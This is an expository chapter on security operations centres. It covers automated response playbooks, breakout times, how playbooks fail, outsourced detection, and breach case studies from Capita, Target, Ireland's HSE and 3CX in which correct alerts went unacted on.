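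A playbook is as narrow as a detection rule, but a rule can only raise an alert, while a playbook can isolate a machine or lock someone out of their account. Its limits are still easy to state. Its author sets the task, the lookups determine what evidence it uses, and anyone can read the full list of actions. Its task ends when the ticket is closed, so if the intruder returns an hour later, the playbook does nothing until another alert starts it.

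*Cyber Autonomy* (2020) compares writing a playbook to setting up a problem for planning software, where people first have to describe the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. But a planner would then work out the sequence of actions itself, whereas the author of a playbook also supplies the sequence.

Many playbooks are written for human readers and are less exact. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that these often run to more than 40 pages and prescribe actions too vague to carry out directly. The paper presents an AI system that writes two- or three-page plans instead. An instruction to "contain the affected systems" leaves the reader to decide which systems and how, so the bounds on the response depend on the reader's role and permissions.

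### Why some containment needs approval in advance

Breakout time, the time from first access to lateral movement, is the usual measure of how fast an intruder spreads. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) adds that the fastest case took four minutes and that the data came from ReliaQuest's own customers. CrowdStrike sells EDR software and ReliaQuest sells automated response, so both benefit when customers worry about speed. The averages also leave out intrusions that defenders stopped on the first machine, because those have no breakout time.

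Kutscher (2026) reports a much shorter time, 22 seconds, but for a different interval, in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident response business, Mandiant. Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then hand over their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher therefore advises companies to rewrite playbooks that treat routine malware alerts as minor.

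Even the averages leave little time for people to respond. In the Eindhoven trial, analysts took a median of 16.5 minutes on an attack alert. If a senior analyst then takes 20 minutes, the decision comes after more than 36 minutes, even with no queue. Some companies are far slower. In 2023, the outsourcing firm Capita took 58 hours to isolate a machine after an alert.

Approving isolation in advance makes more sense for some machines than for others. As with escalation, there is a threshold. Isolating at once is better when the probability that the alert is real exceeds the cost of isolating the machine divided by the extra loss from waiting for a person. If isolating a laptop costs $100 in lost work and waiting costs $20,000, the threshold is 0.5%. If disconnecting the warehouse server costs $30,000 and waiting costs $100,000, the threshold is 30%, and few alerts are that reliable before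 somebody has investigated them.

Even 0.5% is too high an estimate for the Word rule alone, because the sales template causes all but about 0.03% of its alerts. The lookups in steps 2 to 4 are meant to raise that probability before the software acts.

None of this helps against an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds, because the playbook checks only after a minute whether the isolation worked. The company then depends on whatever already makes spreading difficult.

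### How playbooks fail

The most basic failure is a missing branch. Suppose step 7 covers ordinary accounts and administrators, but the alert involves an account that forty warehouse scanners share. CACAO lets authors leave out the "on_false" branch of a condition, in which case the playbook moves on. The ticket could then close with the stolen password still working.

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, November 2026) shows a similar problem on a larger scale. The researchers simulated companies with hundreds of thousands of recorded events and hid 74 kinds of attack in them. They then compared AI agents with four playbooks, each a fixed sequence of lookups written by experts. The playbooks covered account takeover, phishing, malware and data loss, but the attacks also included poisoned software builds and misuse of cloud permissions. The agents found significantly more of the evidence.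 The researchers work for a security vendor, and a mature SOC would have more than four playbooks, but no SOC has a playbook for every kind of attack.

A playbook may also lack information about what a machine is used for. The manufacturer's inventory might correctly list a device as a laptop but omit that it runs the label printer on the packing line. Isolating that laptop would stop the trucks, just as disconnecting the server would.

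Changes to other companies' software cause failures that are harder to notice. Suppose the EDR vendor changes its interface so that a request to isolate a laptop returns "accepted" immediately and goes into a queue. The playbook may treat this as success and continue while the laptop is still online. The OASIS standard doesn't prevent this because it leaves the definition of a successful step to each product. The check in step 6 prevents it unless the vendor also changes the part of the interface that the check uses.

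Containment can do more damage than an attack would have. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends involving developers and lawyers as well as security staff in deciding what to automate, because a response may disrupt in-house software or break regulations. Antivirus software, which is also authorized in advance to act, has caused this kind of damage. In April 2010, a McAfee update misidentified svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows XP, as a virus. Computers around the world quarantined the file, lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. An analyst who made the same mistake would probably have disabled one computer before noticing.

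For this reason, a sensible playbook also limits how often it may act, for example to five laptops an hour without a person's approval. *AgentSOC* (2026), a proposed AI system for SOCs, starts each response with a dry run that changes nothing and prepares a way to undo the real response. Undoing an isolation reconnects the laptop but doesn't recover the hours of work lost.

### When containment warns the intruder

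The hardest failure to fix occurs when every step of a playbook works but removes only the known foothold. The intruder notices and still has other footholds. Kutscher reports that attackers exploit badly configured certificate services to create administrator accounts that let them keep access even after defenders reset passwords. Another intruder's backdoor, BRICKSTORM, runs on network devices that cannot support EDR software and routinely survives standard cleanup.

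On May 31, 2016, during the intrusion at the US Democratic National Committee, one of the intruders looked up what the committee's security company had published about their malware, according to the 2018 US indictment of twelve Russian military intelligence officers. The company took steps to remove the intruders in June, but a Linux version of the malware stayed on the network until about October.

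Defenders may do better to watch a patient spy quietly until they have found all the footholds and can remove them together, but waiting could be disastrous if the intruder is a ransomware gang. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had been hired as IT workers under false identities. The same malware alert could call for opposite responses depending on who is behind it and what they want, and the playbook for laptops has no step for finding this out. The company can only decide in advance whether it would rather risk acting too early or too late. For ordinary laptops, it will usually choose to act at once, because criminals are the more common threat and isolating a single laptop reveals fairly little to the intruder.

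An attacker can also trigger the response on purpose. If a playbook disables any account after repeated wrong passwords, someone who knows the staff's usernames can lock out the whole company. Malware has caused similar lockouts by accident. In 2017, IBM's researchers reported that QakBot, a program for stealing banking details, guessed so many passwords while spreading that it locked hundreds to thousands of employees at affected companies out of their accounts. Limiting automatic actions would reduce the damage, but if the limit is five, an intruder who knows this can trigger responses on five unimportant laptops before attacking a sixth machine.

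### How much response is automatic

There is little public evidence on how many responses run without a person. Automatic blocking handled 45% of alerts at the research center NCSA, but blocking an outside sender is about the least disruptive form of containment, so the figure is weak evidence about how often laptops or accounts are contained automatically. ReliaQuest's *threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* reports average containment times of four minutes with the company's AI product and 16 hours by hand. Those averages don't show how many responses were automatic, and customers may leave the harder cases to people, which would widen the gap.

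Counting the organizations that own SOAR software would overstate how much they automate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an expensive platform may go unused if staff distrust automatic responses or lack the skills to maintain it. The centre considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organizations without an established SIEM and an experienced team.

### After Gartner's verdict

In 2024, the research firm Gartner placed SOAR at the bottom of the "trough of disillusionment" in its report on IT service management. Torq's *Gartner Says “SOAR Is Obsolete” in ITSM Hype Cycle* quotes two of the reasons. Playbooks need continuous development and upkeep, as other software does, and customers found it hard to justify the cost. Torq sells a competing product, so it has an interest in calling SOAR obsolete, but the complaint about upkeep fits the failures above, because an engineer has to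 update the playbook for every missing branch or changed interface.

According to Torq, Gartner saw generative AI as a way forward. AI agents can choose their own lookups, so nobody has to anticipate each case. *AgentSOC*, for instance, tailors each response to the situation, using a short list of actions such as ending a session or restricting privileges. It sends responses with a large expected impact to analysts and runs the others automatically, partly through SOAR platforms. *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise keeps SOAR as the layer that carries out decisions. These designs replace the playbook's decision logic but keep much of the software that carries out the response.

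There is a good reason to keep fixed playbooks for that second part. In the experiment by Amouyal and colleagues, the agents found 82% to 88% of the addresses and other traces that belonged to an attack, but only 61% to 72% of those they reported were correct. An analyst can work with a list like that. Software that blocked everything on it would be wrong about a third of the time. (The main tests used GPT-5.5, and newer models may be more precise.)

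*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents investigate but make no changes themselves. To isolate a laptop, for example, an agent has to call a playbook. People have reviewed and tested the playbook, so it can hold permissions that the agent cannot get. This limits the agent to approved actions, but it could still have the playbook isolate the wrong laptop. The playbook therefore needs its own checks, such as looking up the machine in the inventory.

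Agents may also make playbooks easier to write. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), which covers operational incidents in general, describes how to turn successful agent runs into fixed workflows. At first, an agent handles a new kind of incident without fixed steps. After repeated successes, a template fixes the order of the steps and uses the language model only to interpret information. Ordinary code can replace the model after at least 50 successful runs in which the model classified cases consistently at least 99% of the time. The code must also pass a full set of tests and a human review, and handle every input variation seen so far. An attacker can still do something the code doesn't cover, so the system sends novel incidents back to an agent.

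## Breaches in which alerts fired and the attack went on

In 2023, the outsourcing company Capita took 58 hours to isolate a laptop after receiving a correct alert. It had a sensible written procedure for that alert, but nobody started it in time. Correct alerts also failed to prompt a timely response in the 2013 theft of card details from the American retailer Target, the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, and the 2023 attack on users of 3CX's office phone software. In the 3CX attack, people saw the alerts and decided they were wrong.

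### An alert that waited 58 hours

The fullest account of the Capita breach is the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), in which the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million. It gives this timeline:

| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 22, 7:52 | An employee's laptop downloads a malicious script, probably from a website |
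| March 22, 8:00 | EDR software raises an alert |
| March 22, 12:21 | The intruder logs in with an administrator account that has power over the whole network |
| March 23, 13:06 | Security software detects malware reading passwords from the laptop's browsers |
| March 24, 18:07 | The SOC isolates the laptop |
| March 28 | Staff notice suspicious activity on three devices and take them offline |
| March 29, 9:22 | Capita declares a major incident |
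| March 29, 17:26 | The intruder starts copying data out |
| March 31, 0:22 | The intruder starts running ransomware |

The first alert was very clear. It was rated P2, the second highest of four priority levels, and contained the phrases "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation". It also gave the laptop's network address and the procedure to follow, runbook 5. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour. At about 8:50, software sent the SOC another alert because the first was overdue. But the SOC seems to have had only one analyst per shift, so the second alert probably went to the same analyst, who was already behind.

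The SOC also could not take the laptop off the network immediately and had to raise a ticket for its removal. Capita told the regulator that its EDR software had stopped the script automatically. The ICO found this hard to reconcile with the company's earlier answers, and pointed out that the script had in any case run long enough to download two more programs. One was QakBot, malware often used to prepare for a ransomware attack. The other was Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for imitating attackers, which real attackers use to control machines.

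The ICO concluded that isolating the laptop within an hour, or even within four, would probably have confined the attack to that one device. The timeline supports this, since the intruder took more than four hours to get administrator access. The conclusion isn't certain, because the intruder may have stolen passwords before then that would have worked from another machine.

By March 24, isolating the laptop achieved much less because the intruder could continue elsewhere. A playbook could have contained the attack at 8:00 on March 22, but after 12:21 somebody had to work out everything the intruder had done with an administrator's account. Under Runbook 5, analysts were supposed to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone did. On March 28, Capita reconnected the laptop after a clean antivirus scan. The intruder eventually took nearly a terabyte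 of data, including records on about 6.7 million people.

### An alert that reached headquarters

At Target, too, detectors raised alerts before the intruders had taken any card details out of the network. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, pieces the case together from press reports and outside experts, because Target had not finished its own investigation.

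The intruders got into Target's network on November 12, 2013, with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By November 30 they had put malware on most of the company's tills to copy card details, and were installing a program on an internal server to send those details out. Symantec's antivirus software had detected malicious behavior on that server around November 28. FireEye, a system for detecting malware, raised an urgent alert on November 30 when the intruders installed the program, and more when they updated it over the next three days. It also identified the outside servers to which the stolen data would go, and the first data left on December 2.

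*Bloomberg Businessweek*, one of the Senate staff's main sources, reported that Target's monitoring team in Bangalore saw the FireEye alerts on November 30 and notified the SOC in Minneapolis, which did not act. Target learned of the breach from the US Department of Justice on December 12.

So the detectors and the handover from Bangalore worked, but nobody in Minneapolis concluded, or at least acted on the conclusion, that an intruder had control of a server. The public record doesn't show whether staff there examined the server and thought it was fine or never looked at it. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff suggest that analysts may have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alerts frequently.

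FireEye could also have deleted the program automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. Automatic deletion might have saved many of the 40 million stolen card numbers, because it would have removed the program two days before any data left. The intruders would still have had malware on the tills and a way into the network. They updated their program twice in three days, so they would probably have noticed the deletion and tried something else. Target would have gained time, which would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate.

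### The same intruder in several organizations

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services. In the early hours of May 14, 2021, an intruder ran Conti ransomware on its network. HSE management later estimated that the attack had encrypted 80% of its computer systems. Recovery took more than four months, even though the attackers released the decryption key within a week.

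PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, traces the attack to a spreadsheet that an employee opened on March 18. On March 31, the antivirus software on the employee's computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, a program for stealing Windows passwords. But the software was set only to monitor, so it recorded the two programs and let them run. The intruder did little for the next five weeks. On May 7 they moved to the HSE's servers, where the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six machines.

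The HSE had no SOC, and its staff did not notice these alerts until its security software supplier wrote to them. On May 12 the supplier asked for a full scan of two servers, and the HSE ran it the same day. On May 13 the supplier wrote again to report that at least 16 systems had had unresolved alerts since May 7. The HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers.

Meanwhile the intruder had spread to hospitals on the same national network. On May 10, one of them, which the review calls Hospital C, asked its own security supplier whether Cobalt Strike alerts were a cause for concern. The supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. But the software had failed to quarantine the files, and four days later Hospital C was among the ransomware's victims.

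Hospital A, by contrast, brought in incident responders on May 12, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. It also asked the HSE about two addresses that seemed to be involved in the attack, both of which belonged to HSE servers. The HSE investigated and, about twelve hours before the ransomware ran, wrongly concluded that it was under threat from Hospital A, "not the other way around".

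Ireland's Department of Health received a warning from its security supplier on May 13. The department contacted the national cyber security center and called in responders, who installed EDR software on most of its computers within hours. When the intruder ran the ransomware that night, the software blocked it on nearly all of the department's systems. Hospital A also escaped encryption, but the ransomware encrypted systems at the HSE and six other hospitals.

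The organizations faced the same intruder in the same week, so this is about as close to a controlled comparison as real breaches offer. PwC thinks the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had responded in the same way. That seems right, although the HSE had a harder job. It had over 70,000 devices, many running outdated software, and could not have installed EDR on all of them in a day, whereas Hospital A already had a suitable security tool. Even at Hospital A, the intruder had opened files before the responders acted.

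At both successful organizations, someone decided early on that the alerts meant an intruder and called in people to look for one. At the Department of Health, EDR, a bounded component, did the blocking, but it was in place only because someone had concluded the day before that there was an intruder.

*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, compares the HSE's 57 days from infection to discovery with an average of 207 days. The comparison makes the HSE look better than it should, because the HSE discovered the intrusion when its computers stopped working, and the intruder in effect chose when that happened.

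### Alerts about a trusted program

In March 2023, hackers linked to North Korea hid malicious code in an update to the desktop phone app of 3CX, which had more than 600,000 customers. 3CX had signed the update, which normally assures customers that a program comes from its maker and that nobody has altered it since.

On March 22, 3CX customers who used SentinelOne's EDR software began getting alerts about the 3CX app. The software blocked the app because it showed signs of injecting code into other programs. Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious* describes a discussion on 3CX's forum in which one customer asked whether other security products were doing the same. Several users decided that the alerts were false positives and created exceptions to let the app run. Forum moderators advised people to raise the problem with SentinelOne, according to TechTarget.

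3CX did check its app, according to a statement by its chief executive, Nick Galea, reproduced in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). The company ran the app through VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. VirusTotal found nothing, then or a few days later, and Galea said that false alarms were not unusual for internet phone apps. 3CX changed its mind only when the security company CrowdStrike sent it details of the attack.

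The clean VirusTotal scan was weaker evidence than 3CX thought, because such scans rely mainly on signatures and this malware was new. SentinelOne's software had reacted to the app's behavior, so a clean scan of the file could not show that the alert was wrong. Elastic (2023) found that the malware waited about seven days before contacting its operators, so watching the app might not have helped either.

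Elastic also warned users not to create exceptions for these alerts. But the security company ReversingLabs reported that many organizations, including managed providers, had already set their tools to trust the app. This turned off detection for the app after the tools had correctly flagged it.

To reach the correct conclusion, 3CX would have had to suspect that hackers were inside its own software development system. How they got in was even less obvious. Zetter reports in *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* that investigators traced the breach to a 3CX employee who had downloaded a financial trading program, which the hackers had also tampered with.

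### Four causes

The failures after the alerts fall into four groups, although most of the cases involve more than one.

| | Capita | Target | HSE | 3CX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Apparently one analyst per shift | Not known | About 15 security staff, no SOC | No sign of it |
| No authority to act | SOC had to request isolation | Bangalore had to rely on Minneapolis | HSE could not set security rules for hospitals | Customers could not inspect how 3CX built the app |
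| Lost context | Nobody connected the script with QakBot | Generic alert name | Staff confused attacker and victim | 3CX relied on a clean scan |
| No inference about purpose | Laptop reconnected after a clean scan | Not known | Servers scanned and restarted | Everyone trusted the signed update |

Understaffing explains less about these failures than it seems to. Capita blamed an unusually large number of alerts, and its P2 alerts had doubled in March. But its SOC responded to 25% of P2 alerts within the hour that month and to only 19% in January, when there were far fewer. The ICO suspected poor training and inefficient procedures as well as understaffing. The HSE's security team was tiny, and two of its members were students, yet it answered its supplier's email of May 12 the same day. A larger team with the same training might only have run the scan sooner. The HSE also had a contract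 for emergency help from outside experts but did not use it until after the ransomware had run.

**No authority to act.** Capita's SOC could not isolate a laptop on its own. That would have been easy to fix, since the maker of its EDR product advertised that analysts could quarantine a machine from within the product. At the HSE, lack of authority mattered less. Hospitals began reporting encrypted systems at 2:50 on May 14, and on a call at 5:10 staff decided to disconnect the entire national health network. If they could do that within two and a half hours, they could surely have isolated six servers the week before, but they hadn't concluded that they needed to.

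**Lost context.** Handovers between organizations can lose context just as those between tiers do. Hospital A knew that it was the one under attack, but the HSE received two addresses and a question, and worked out the wrong answer. (Outside suppliers complicate this further, because their contracts determine what they see and what they may do.)

The defenders in these breaches did not infer that an intruder was pursuing a goal, though they did not need to know exactly what the goal was. Target's analysts could have acted without knowing that the thieves were after card numbers, but they needed to see malware as a sign that a person had got in and would keep going. Scanning a server shows whether a malicious file is still there, but the HSE needed to know who had put it there and what else they could reach. Antivirus software can stop once it has deleted a file, but if the people who receive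 its alerts also stop there, nobody is pursuing the intruder.

### Whether anyone needed to connect the dots

After a breach, people often say that the organization had all the evidence but nobody connected it. This suggests the remedy is to link alerts better, for instance with provenance graphs.

In the Capita breach, the first alert alone was reason enough to isolate the laptop, and Capita's own procedure covered how to deal with it. A system that linked it to later alerts would have given a fuller account of an attack that Capita should already have stopped.

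Correlating the alerts at Target would have helped a little, because two separate products had implicated the same server within days, which made a false positive much less likely. But an urgent malware alert about an internal server was reason enough on its own to investigate.

The HSE breach is the best example of a failure to connect evidence. By May 13 the HSE had its supplier's list of at least 16 systems and a question from Hospital A about two HSE servers, but PwC found that it never linked them. Linking them should have raised doubt that Hospital A was the source of the attack. But Cobalt Strike on six servers justified an investigation on May 7, before the hospital had written to anyone.

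3CX's customers compared their alerts, found that many companies were getting the same ones about the same app, and wrongly concluded that SentinelOne had made a mistake. The inference was reasonable, since a faulty detection rule usually causes identical alerts at many companies at once. But a malicious update does too, and the customers gave that less common explanation too little weight.

Better correlation would therefore have been most useful in the middle of the HSE attack. Capita needed to respond quickly to one alert, and in the 3CX case someone needed to question a trusted supplier.

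### Alerts that nobody investigates afterward

All of these accounts are biased by hindsight. An investigator starts with a breach, works backward and finds the alerts that mattered. The investigator doesn't usually count the similar alerts that analysts rightly closed, and there may be thousands of those because intrusions are so rare.

The Senate Commerce Committee staff's report on the Target breach doesn't give the number of "malware.binary" alerts FireEye raised that year, so readers can't judge from it how badly the analysts in Minneapolis performed. Ignoring one of ten alerts in a year would have been inexcusable. But no team could have examined a thousand a day, and in that case the mistake was running the detector without tuning it.

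Around the time of the 3CX attack, according to Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, Microsoft's Defender software wrongly labeled many Zoom addresses as malicious and flooded security teams with alerts. An analyst who dismissed that month's Zoom and 3CX alerts because both were well-known communication tools would have been right about Zoom but missed a real attack involving 3CX.

3CX could still have investigated more thoroughly than its customers, because it had far more at stake. If one in 1,000 such complaints about a signed update reveals a real compromise, and a proper investigation costs $5,000, then finding one compromise costs $5 million on average. That could be worth it for a company with 600,000 customers, but the other 999 investigations would seem like a waste of money, and a manager would be under pressure to stop them.

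The case against Capita relies much less on hindsight. Capita had set the alert's priority level, the one-hour target and the runbook before it knew how the attack would end. The ICO also found that 16 other SOC services promised to respond to alerts of this level in just over an hour on average. Capita objected that its target was a deliberately ambitious internal goal. But it had met the target for fewer than 30% of P2 alerts in every month since November 2022, and a 58-hour response would have been later than any of the 16 services promised.

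Those monthly figures may also help explain why the problem lasted. Most of the late responses were presumably to harmless alerts, so a SOC can be late hundreds of times and see nothing go wrong, which makes adding staff look like a low priority. Capita had identified improvements to its SOC in September 2022 and approved them in January 2023, two months before the attack.

The Irish comparison is also fairly robust, because Hospital A and the Department of Health acted before they knew what the intruder would do. But it is a selected case, since nobody commissions a public review when a hospital loses a day resetting 4,500 passwords over a false alert. The comparison is good evidence that acting early worked against this intruder, but weak evidence of how often an organization should accept that much disruption.

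An organization can avoid some of this problem by checking its own records before an incident. The HSE could have counted how often its antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on a server in an ordinary year. If it was only once or twice, a rule to investigate every case would have taken little work to follow, and the HSE could have adopted it without knowing about Conti.

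## What is lost when detection and response belong to different companies

Ireland's health service learned of its unresolved alerts from an outside supplier, which gave the warning but left the response to the health service. Many organizations divide the work this way on purpose, by paying a managed provider to watch for intruders. Contracts vary, but most resemble one of these arrangements:

| | Monitoring only | Managed detection and response | Shared |
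|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider sees | Logs and alerts that the customer forwards | Usually also EDR records from the customer's computers | The customer's own SIEM and EDR |
| What it may do | Search the logs, open a ticket, phone the customer | Also isolate machines and disable accounts, within agreed limits | Whatever the customer allows for its shifts or its tier |
| What crosses the boundary | The alert, a severity and some advice | A report of what the provider did and what remains to be done | A case record to which both sides add notes |

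*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) includes an account from an analyst at an outsourced SOC. Under its agreement, the provider only detected incidents and the client responded, so the first reaction was fast but the whole response could be slow. In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022) studied a provider that told customers about severe incidents so that they could defend themselves. The provider's log recorded when it had opened, responded to and closed each incident and whether it had told the customer, but had no field for what the customer did next.

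### The context that stays behind

Employees learn many things about their company that a provider's analyst has no easy way to know:

- **Which machines matter.** A server's name doesn't reveal that every truck needs a packing list from it.
- **Planned changes.** A new backup job sends a lot of encrypted data out at night, as a thief would.
- **Who is traveling.** A login from Lisbon is normal for an employee who is there this week.
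- **What was odd last month.** The help desk may remember a strange request to reset a password, which raised no alert.

Software has the same problem. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners, ten of them at managed SOCs. A manager at an in-house SOC said that an AI tool kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information about the company's normal processes.

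Providers try to learn about their customers. In interviews by Vermeer and colleagues, staff at eight of nine organizations described an introductory period, usually several weeks, in which they ask about a client's network, its most valuable machines and any unusual software. But travel plans and maintenance schedules go out of date within days. Staff turnover adds to the problem because each new analyst must get to know every customer from scratch, as Tines' *Tier-1 alert triage for MSSPs* points out. (Tines sells automation to providers, so it has an interest in stressing this.) Some providers also manage their customers' IT, as NSA and CISA's *Mitigate Risks from Managed Service Providers in Cloud Environments* (2024) notes. These providers should know about planned changes, but they are then partly checking their own work.

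The customer lacks information too, because it usually sees only what the provider passes on. At the provider in the 2022 study, analysts considered 1.2% of 62 million alerts worth investigating. If they wrongly dismissed one of the others, the customer had little chance of noticing.

### One alert, two companies

Suppose the manufacturer hires a provider for monitoring only. If an alert involves confirmed malware or a server on the contract's list of critical machines, the provider must phone within 15 minutes. For other suspicious alerts, it must open a ticket within an hour, and the manufacturer must answer by the end of the next working day. In August the manufacturer moved its packing lists to a new server, WH-07, but nobody added the server to the contract's list of critical machines.

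At 1:10 on a Saturday in October, a purchasing manager's account logs in from Lisbon and connects to WH-07. The provider's analyst finds that the address belongs to an ordinary Portuguese internet company, that the account has normal permissions and that the server isn't on the list. The manager may be traveling in Portugal, so at 1:40 the analyst opens a ticket asking the manufacturer to check.

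At 8:40 on Monday, a technician at the manufacturer reads the ticket, remembers that the manager went to a trade fair in Lisbon last week, and replies that the trip was genuine. The provider closes the ticket and adds an exclusion for that account's logins from Portugal.

But the manager flew home on Thursday. Someone else has the password and has had access to WH-07 for more than 55 hours, and their next login from Lisbon will not raise an alert.

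Both companies kept to the contract. The provider used 30 of its 60 minutes, and the manufacturer answered on the first working morning. Together they had enough information to recognize the attack. The manufacturer could have looked up the date of the flight home, and it knew what WH-07 was for. Another analyst at the provider had seen password attempts from the same Portuguese address at two other customers that weekend. The ticket included none of this. It did include the time of the login, but the technician was answering a question about a trip.

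The provider could have locked this account before 2:00 if it had been authorized to disable ordinary accounts. If the login had been genuine, the lock would have kept the manager out for the weekend. But if the contract had limited that authority to urgent alerts, the provider still couldn't have locked the account, because the outdated list caused this alert to be classed as ordinary.

### What the studies found about providers

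Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 people, five of whom worked in outsourced SOCs. Three of those five named something that slowed their response, compared with three of the 13 in internal SOCs. One of the three in outsourced SOCs was short of staff. The other two had problems between provider and customer. One had to wait for customers to act, and the other lacked complete lists of customers' machines and mentioned restrictions in the contracts.

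The researchers also asked interviewees how well they understood the environment they were defending. Two of the three managers of outsourced SOCs rated their understanding as poor, while the other 16 interviewees rated theirs as high. One of the two managers said that clients had sent alerts from devices the provider had never agreed to monitor, usually because the client's IT and security staff had not talked to each other.

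These numbers are small and self-reported. Internal SOCs have some of the same trouble. Across both kinds of SOC, 71% of analysts and 60% of managers who discussed network visibility complained that they had too little of it. Bringing detection back in-house would not give a company an inventory it never had.

Customers also struggle to judge a provider's work. Even within SOCs, half of the analysts thought the performance metrics were ineffective, but only 10% of the managers agreed. One analyst found the SOC's automatic reports ambiguous, while that analyst's manager thought they were perfect. A customer reading a provider's monthly summary is even further from the work than a manager. In the invented case, the October summary would show that the provider opened the ticket on time and that the alert was harmless.

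Vermeer and colleagues concluded that SOCs provide "enough" security to keep their clients content. At one organization, clients were satisfied with less monitoring than the interviewee considered ideal. SOCs seldom learn of the attacks they miss, so the customer can't easily tell whether a quiet month means there were no intruders or the provider missed them.

### Why outsourcing can still be the better choice

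Without a provider, the manufacturer might not have looked at the Saturday alert until Monday. Keeping one analyst on shift at all times takes about five employees. A company with 20 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would give them less than three and a half hours of work a day in total. Seven such companies could share one analyst per shift if their alerts arrived evenly, and each would pay for less than one employee.

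A provider's analysts also see far more attacks than a single company's own analysts do. The provider in the 2022 study watched hundreds of networks, and in about nine years its analysts recorded 13,589 incidents that carried some risk, or roughly four a day. Of these, 106 were successful break-ins, about one a month. If the provider had 200 customers on average, each had a break-in about once every 17 years, so an analyst employed by one customer could see no more than one in a whole career there.

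That experience can improve detection. The provider wrote its own rules for serious threats to its customers that it thought the commercial collections missed. According to Vermeer and colleagues, these made up about 3% of all its rules but were involved in 27% of the real incidents. Investigations prompted by the provider's own rules found a real incident 74% of the time on average, compared with 65% to 68% for rules from the commercial collections.

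This is good evidence that rules written for particular customers are worth having. It is weaker evidence for outsourcing, because a large company could write such rules for itself. A provider does have more networks to test them on. At one provider, staff tried out new rules on several of the biggest customers and put them into service if they stayed quiet. (A rule that is quiet there may still be noisy at a small customer with unusual software.)

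A provider gains less from having many customers if its analysts can't compare them. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that customers each get their own server because their data "have to be physically separated", and an engineer at another provider said that mixing the data should not even be possible. Customers have good reason to want this separation, since the logs contain sensitive information. But a provider can share an attacker's address among its analysts without sharing any customer's records. In the invented case, that would have given the analyst a strong reason to doubt the business trip.

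### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (NCSC-UK, 2022), joint advice from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, recommends that contracts clearly identify who owns each security role and responsibility. That is sensible, but the manufacturer's contract already did so. It also needed to say who could make decisions at 1:40 on a Saturday and who had to keep the server list up to date.

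The most direct remedy is to let the provider contain an attack without waiting for the customer's approval, but the interviews by Vermeer and colleagues show a drawback. One security company, whose system automatically blocked any traffic matching a rule, refused to use outside rule collections because their false positives would have cut off its clients' legitimate traffic. A government SOC had switched from blocking traffic to only sending alerts, partly for the same reason. A provider whose mistakes interrupt its customers' business will prefer rules that trigger only when an attack is nearly certain, and these miss more attacks.

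Authority also makes the provider a more attractive target. CISA (2022) said the agencies expected state-backed groups to attack providers more often, to reach both the providers and their customers. An intruder inside the provider could use whatever permissions its analysts have. Letting the provider disable accounts is therefore safer than letting it create them, and an hourly limit like the one for playbooks would also help.

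Another remedy is for the manufacturer to give the provider's analysts continuous access to its inventory, its schedule of IT changes and its staff calendar, instead of sharing information only once at the start. The evidence for this is indirect. A manager at one outsourced SOC blamed slow responses on the lack of a full inventory, but nobody measured how much faster the SOC would have been with one. An inventory isn't always necessary. At a university where students constantly connected new devices, the SOC looked up who had logged in to a machine instead of keeping a list of machines, and an interviewee told Kokulu and colleagues that incomplete visibility had not been a problem there.

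The two companies could also practice together by staging a harmless version of the Saturday login, without warning the people on shift, and timing how long it takes someone to disable the account. None of these studies measured whether such exercises help. Still, one exercise would probably have shown the manufacturer that its list was out of date, with little disruption beyond one disturbed night.

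### When a component's limits keep its knowledge in

The provider in the invented case is a well-bounded component by the four tests. The contract sets its task, it sees only the logs it receives, it can do little except open tickets, and its duty ends when a ticket closes. The tests cover what a component can learn and do, but not how much of what it learns reaches the person who has to decide. The manufacturer still controlled its accounts and servers, but it decided what to do with them without knowing about the attempts on the other two customers.

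Limiting what the provider can do doesn't require limiting what it can report. Its analysts could be allowed to phone the manufacturer whenever they have doubts, without gaining any power over the manufacturer's machines. But most of the calls would be about real business trips, and people who are woken too often stop answering. A report can also mislead, as Hospital A's question misled the Irish health service.

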